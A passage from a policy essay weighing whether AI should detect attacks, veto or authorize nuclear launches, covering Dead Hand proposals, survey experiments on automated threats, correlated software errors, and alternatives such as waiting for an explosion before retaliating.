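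People outside the military also don't know how often officers make either error. The best reply is that if nobody can measure the officers' error rate or the machine's, uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer the officers. But the existing chain has decades of experience, and engineers have repaired some of the faults that caused its false alarms. That record is only weak evidence of safety, but a new machine would have no record at all. This is a reason to introduce a machine slowly, but it would not justify keeping officers who did badly in a realistic test.

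Even a machine that outperformed the officers in such a test might not outperform them at the real task. A good average score can hide poor performance in unfamiliar cases, which are the ones most likely to start a war by mistake. Officers may also do worse in a real crisis than in a test, so this uncertainty isn't in itself a reason to prefer them.

The conclusion would not follow even if all the premises were true, because a state can use both an officer and a machine and require them to agree. Whether this is better than using the machine alone depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

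The argument that a machine need only do better than people is strongest for detecting launches, where testers can check thousands of answers a year, and weaker for judging whether an ambiguous launch is an attack. It hardly applies to authorizing a nuclear strike, because no test can show how much certainty a president should need before killing millions of people.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

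The best-known proposal to automate retaliation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), which takes its name from the Soviet Perimeter system. Lowther and McGiffin argue that the president may soon have too little time to respond, an argument that does not depend on machines being more accurate than people.

Lowther and McGiffin call the shrinking time to respond to an attack "attack-time compression". A submarine's ballistic missile could reach the United States in about 15 minutes, half the time an ICBM needs. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive within six minutes of its launch. Stealthy missiles could also destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected the attack. Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggest an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct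 the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, without waiting for them to explode.

This was one of four options in their article. The other three were for the United States to build forces better able to survive a first strike, to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, or to place missiles close to its enemies to put them under the same time pressure. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that, whichever solution the country chose, their main concern was the shrinking decision time.

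Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks, was more definite and proposed a system with two modes. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the analysis of a warning and show the president the response closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to one of those choices and authorize the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

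The case for this system rests partly on human weakness. A president who decides in six minutes may panic or go along with the way an adviser presents the options, as volunteers did in experiments. Software doesn't get tired or frightened. War on the Rocks adds that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so they could face such a decision for the first time in a real attack. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, says he isn't sure how much comfort to take from having a person make the final decision when that person may be a stressed president with five minutes to choose.

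These are good reasons to prepare presidents, but manual mode would address most of them. The president could think about the options in peacetime, practise with simulated warnings and still make the final decision. But whoever wrote the scenarios and the list of responses could still influence the choice.

Automatic mode makes retaliation possible when the president is dead or out of contact, and it could respond faster than a person. But choosing a response in advance does not help anyone judge whether a warning is true. A program that compared warnings with its list of attacks would have treated the November 1979 test scenario as real unless it also checked the sensors.

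O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that decision time has shrunk so much. He points out that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long distance and so would give leaders more time, although they might not know its target. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, the Poseidon, could hit a port but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien concedes that cruise missiles fired from a submarine near the coast could threaten Washington, but says this danger is decades old. He is right, but that doesn't mean the United States has solved it. Lowther and McGiffin have a stronger case when they cite these missiles than when they cite glide vehicles.

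### Would an automated threat deter more?

An enemy might hope to kill the president before he or she can order retaliation, or expect the president to be too afraid to order it. Automated retaliation is supposed to remove both hopes. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the case of an aggressor, who could benefit from the same logic.

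Their imaginary crisis takes place in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia. Participants first read that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he threatened to answer any such attack with at least one nuclear weapon. This threat took one of two forms, in which either people would control the launch or an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat in both forms.

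Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of Parliament. The table compares the automated threat with the nuclear threat under human control.

| Question | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO defied the threat? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
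| Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Did it make accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by about 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat under human control. The wording may have increased the difference, because the automated version said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. After Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments, the difference in willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant among the public.

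The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimate when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters because an automated threat was unprecedented. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and with only 117 MPs, the size of the effect is uncertain.

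These results are some evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective. They are weaker evidence about an American Dead Hand, because Russia was threatening to answer a conventional attack with a nuclear weapon in order to protect a conquest. People have good reason to doubt such a threat, so automation can do more to make it believable. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is easier to believe without automation. In a real crisis, the target would also have to believe that the automatic system existed and was switched on, whereas participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed this.

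If automation does help a state intimidate others, an aggressor could use it too. Two states might then switch to automatic launch in the same crisis, each expecting the other to back down. A false alarm on either side could start a war that neither government had decided to fight.

### Different software with the same mistake

A more accurate machine can still create a new danger if every command post runs the same software. In June 1980, officers became suspicious of a missile warning partly because different command posts showed different numbers of missiles. Identical software working from the same bad data would show the same number everywhere, which would make a false alarm more convincing.

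The War on the Rocks article replies to this that, in the proposed system, several algorithms of different design would perform each function, and all of them would have to agree before the data went any further. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are unlikely to line up. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) similarly recommends training several algorithms on different data.

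Requiring every program to agree should help if one has a fault the others lack. But the programs would probably use the same sensors and learn from attacks simulated by people with similar assumptions, so they could all misread something those people had not imagined. The requirement also makes it easier to miss an attack. War on the Rocks says that a person must step in when the programs disagree, but in automatic mode there may be nobody left to do so.

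War on the Rocks also points out that about three dozen American accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950 caused no nuclear explosion, thanks to redundant safety features. By the 3/n rule, 36 accidents without an explosion are still compatible with an explosion risk of about 8% per accident. Engineers had other evidence for those safety features, such as tests of the weapons' components, but the accident record alone doesn't show that redundancy would make warning software safe enough.

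People can share mistakes too. They follow the same checklists, look at the same displays and may have the same beliefs about an enemy. These beliefs can also get into software. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected information that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. If a Soviet leader had checked the program's estimate against his own judgement, the same fears would have shaped both. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could similarly worsen human blind spots.

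### Enemies who search for weaknesses

O'Brien expects that an enemy trying to deceive the software would flood American sensors with misleading data in peacetime, then attack the sensors and communication links once fighting began. He contrasts this with the board game Go, which computers play better than people. Go players may hide their intentions, but both can see every stone. In a war, the software might be unable to distinguish real data about the battlefield from false data.

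O'Brien admits that people would struggle with this too, so his argument doesn't show that they would do better. But an enemy that stole a copy of the software could try thousands of deceptions on it and save the one that worked. It couldn't test an American president this way. Designers could run the same kind of search first and fix the weaknesses they found, but the enemy would need only one that they had missed.

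An enemy might also try to disable the launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups of players could hack their opponent's nuclear command. Many used the ability, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. Existing command systems also depend on computers, so they face this danger too. But a Dead Hand would be a poor deterrent if the enemy believed it could switch the system off.

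### Responsibility and the freedom to disobey

O'Brien quotes an old IBM training document that said a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. One could object that accountability would matter little after a nuclear war, when punishing the person responsible would save no one. And a president who switched on an automatic system would still be responsible for doing so.

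Accountability matters more before a launch decision than after it, because it gives people a reason to be careful. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes Petrov as saying he did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. With an automatic system, the president, the programmers and the officers who approved its tests could each feel that somebody else had made the decision. However, fear of blame doesn't always make people cautious about launching. Officers who expect punishment for missing an attack, but not for passing on a false alarm, have a reason to report doubtful warnings as real.

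The political scientist Nathan Orlando defends human control for a related reason in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival* 68.2, April-May 2026). According to a summary by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, he argues that doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, and that people have prevented disasters by not following their instructions. He accepts using AI to analyse data and make systems more reliable, but not to decide on a launch.

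Orlando's historical examples are weaker than his general point. In his account of the 1960 false alarm, staff at the Greenland radar station explained that the signals had come from the moon, so nobody had to disobey. The American officers in 1979 and 1980 relied on a planned check. Petrov did depart from his rules, but Podvig and others dispute Orlando's assumption that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch.

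Sankaran gives another example of human restraint. During Able Archer, parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and the American general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", which suggests that he was lucky, since he did not know how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Perroots broke no rule, but a program that automatically matched every enemy alert would have made the crisis worse.

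The freedom to disobey improves accuracy only if people use it more often when the order is wrong than when it is right. If officers refused 30% of launch orders based on false alarms and 30% of those based on real attacks, they would prevent some wars started by mistake, but they would be no more accurate than a random block on launches. Warning officers like Petrov have evidence that can help them tell a false alarm from a real attack, but launch crews have almost none, because they check only whether the order is genuine. Disobedience can also be dangerous, as when officers rigged their missiles in Montana in 1962.

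Crews could still refuse an order for other reasons, for example if a president ordered an unprovoked nuclear strike in peacetime. An automatic system would remove that possibility unless its designers had planned for it. This matters even if the system never misreads a sensor, because an accurate system could still carry out a bad order.

Orlando doubts that any ban could guarantee that states keep AI out of launch decisions. He also concedes that suspected automation might deter an attacker who would otherwise count on human hesitation. Yet he concludes that automating launch decisions would expose the world to catastrophic risk without making nuclear powers safer. That is hard to reconcile with his point about deterrence, because extra deterrence would be a security benefit. He could more defensibly argue that the benefit is too small and uncertain to justify the risk.

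### An AI that could only block a launch

Many of these objections apply to machines that can start a launch. A machine that could only veto a person's decision to launch would avoid the worst of them. Requiring the person and the machine to agree would reduce erroneous launches but would also increase the chance of failing to respond to a real attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person and a machine would each launch wrongly in 1 of every 1,000 severe false alarms and fail to launch in 5% of real attacks, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree to launch, they launch wrongly in only 1 of every 1,000,000 severe false alarms (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But they respond to only 95% × 95% = 90.25% of real attacks, so failures to launch rise to 9.75%. If either can launch alone, failures to launch fall to 5% × 5% = 0.25%, but wrongful launches are almost double the rate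 for the person or machine alone.

A shared fault, such as test data in the live system, could make both launch wrongly in 1 of every 10,000 severe false alarms. Each would still launch wrongly in 1 of every 1,000 overall.

| Arrangement | Erroneous launches per severe false alarm, independent errors | The same, with the shared fault | Failures to launch in a real attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
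| Person alone or machine alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Both must agree (the veto) | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 9.75% |
| Either can launch | About 2 in 1,000 | About 1.9 in 1,000 | 0.25% |

With the shared fault, the veto makes erroneous launches ten times rarer instead of a thousand times rarer. Making the machine more accurate in other ways would hardly help, because the shared fault would remain.

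The veto can still be worth having, because it prevents about nine of every ten erroneous launches. That is about nine launches prevented per 10,000 severe false alarms, but the veto also causes 475 more failures to respond per 10,000 real attacks. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the veto would be worthwhile only if severe false alarms were more than about 53 times as common as real attacks. If an erroneous launch were ten times as harmful as a failure to respond, that threshold would fall to about five times.

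There have been several severe false alarms and no nuclear missile attacks, which favors the veto, but nobody knows what the ratio of false alarms to attacks will be in the future. It would probably be lower during a war between nuclear powers, because an attack would be more likely. The 9.75% also assumes that the two miss attacks independently. If they always missed the same attacks, the veto would leave the rate at 5%.

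The example assumes that adding a machine doesn't change how the person behaves. But a president might come to treat the absence of a veto as confirmation of an attack. If presidents launched every time the machine allowed it, the rate of erroneous launches would return to the machine's own 1 in 1,000.

A binding veto would also give an enemy a new target. If hackers could make the machine block every launch, they could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles. The president would therefore want the power to override the veto. If presidents overrode half of all vetoes, whether right or wrong, the rate of erroneous launches in the example would be about 1 in 1,800, and failures would be about 7.4%. This gives less protection against erroneous launches than a binding veto, but more than relying on the person alone.

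The nearest published proposal is Sankaran's, for an advisory algorithm without a veto. Trained on past false alarms, it would look for evidence that an alert was false and present it to frightened decision-makers. It could counteract pressure to launch, and it would be easier to accept than a machine that could overrule the president. But it would also have to be trained and tested on simulated attacks, or it might classify every warning as false and give presidents reason to ignore it.

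The Irregular Warfare Center describes a related idea called "default-to-delay", in which unusual data automatically slow the system down instead of speeding up an alert. Delaying a launch order would be less drastic than vetoing it, because the president could still launch once better evidence arrived. But a delay of several minutes could use up all the time available under launch on warning. A delay would work much better in a state that didn't need to launch before incoming missiles landed.

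### Waiting for an explosion

Ending launch on warning would reduce the same risk without relying on AI. A state could rule out launching until a nuclear weapon had exploded on its territory, a condition that none of the historical false alarms met. The shared fault in the example would not be enough to cause a launch either, because test data might fool both the officer and the software but would not cause a nuclear explosion. Sankaran quotes the American defense official Fred Iklé, who said that anyone promising "a totally reliable and safe launch on warning posture" was a fool.

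Lowther and McGiffin's option of a stronger second-strike force comes close to this. The United States would absorb an unexpected attack before deciding how to respond, and it would make its land-based missiles harder to destroy by moving them by road and rail. They list the drawbacks as many American deaths, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and damage to its weapons and command system.

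The deaths are a weak objection to waiting, because launching on warning would not stop the missiles already on their way. It could save lives only by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired. The possible loss of leaders and communications is a more serious objection, and also the best reason for wanting a Dead Hand.

O'Brien proposes several ways to deal with this without automating the decision. The United States could build more mobile command posts and backup communications, or restore mid-air refueling to the next Air Force One so the president could stay in the air longer. It could also give submarine commanders letters of last resort, as British prime ministers do, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. This would also delegate a grave decision, but to people with much more time to find out whether their country has really been attacked. The letters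 would need safeguards, because commanders could mistake a communications failure for the loss of the government.

Waiting for an explosion wouldn't remove every risk. A terrorist bomb or an accident could look like the start of an attack, and sensors could falsely report an explosion. A president might also abandon the policy in a crisis if the forces could still launch on warning. To make the policy harder to reverse, the military would have to change its plans and training, and perhaps build a physical delay into the land-based missiles.

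Engineers can test what this policy depends on more directly than they can test an AI veto. They can disconnect command posts and cut links in an exercise to see whether an order still gets through, although they can't reproduce all the damage of a nuclear war. To test a veto, they would have to estimate how often software and a frightened president would make the same rare mistake. A state that waited could still use AI to improve its warnings. It would have more time to move its leaders and bombers to safety, and it could bring them back if the alarm was false.
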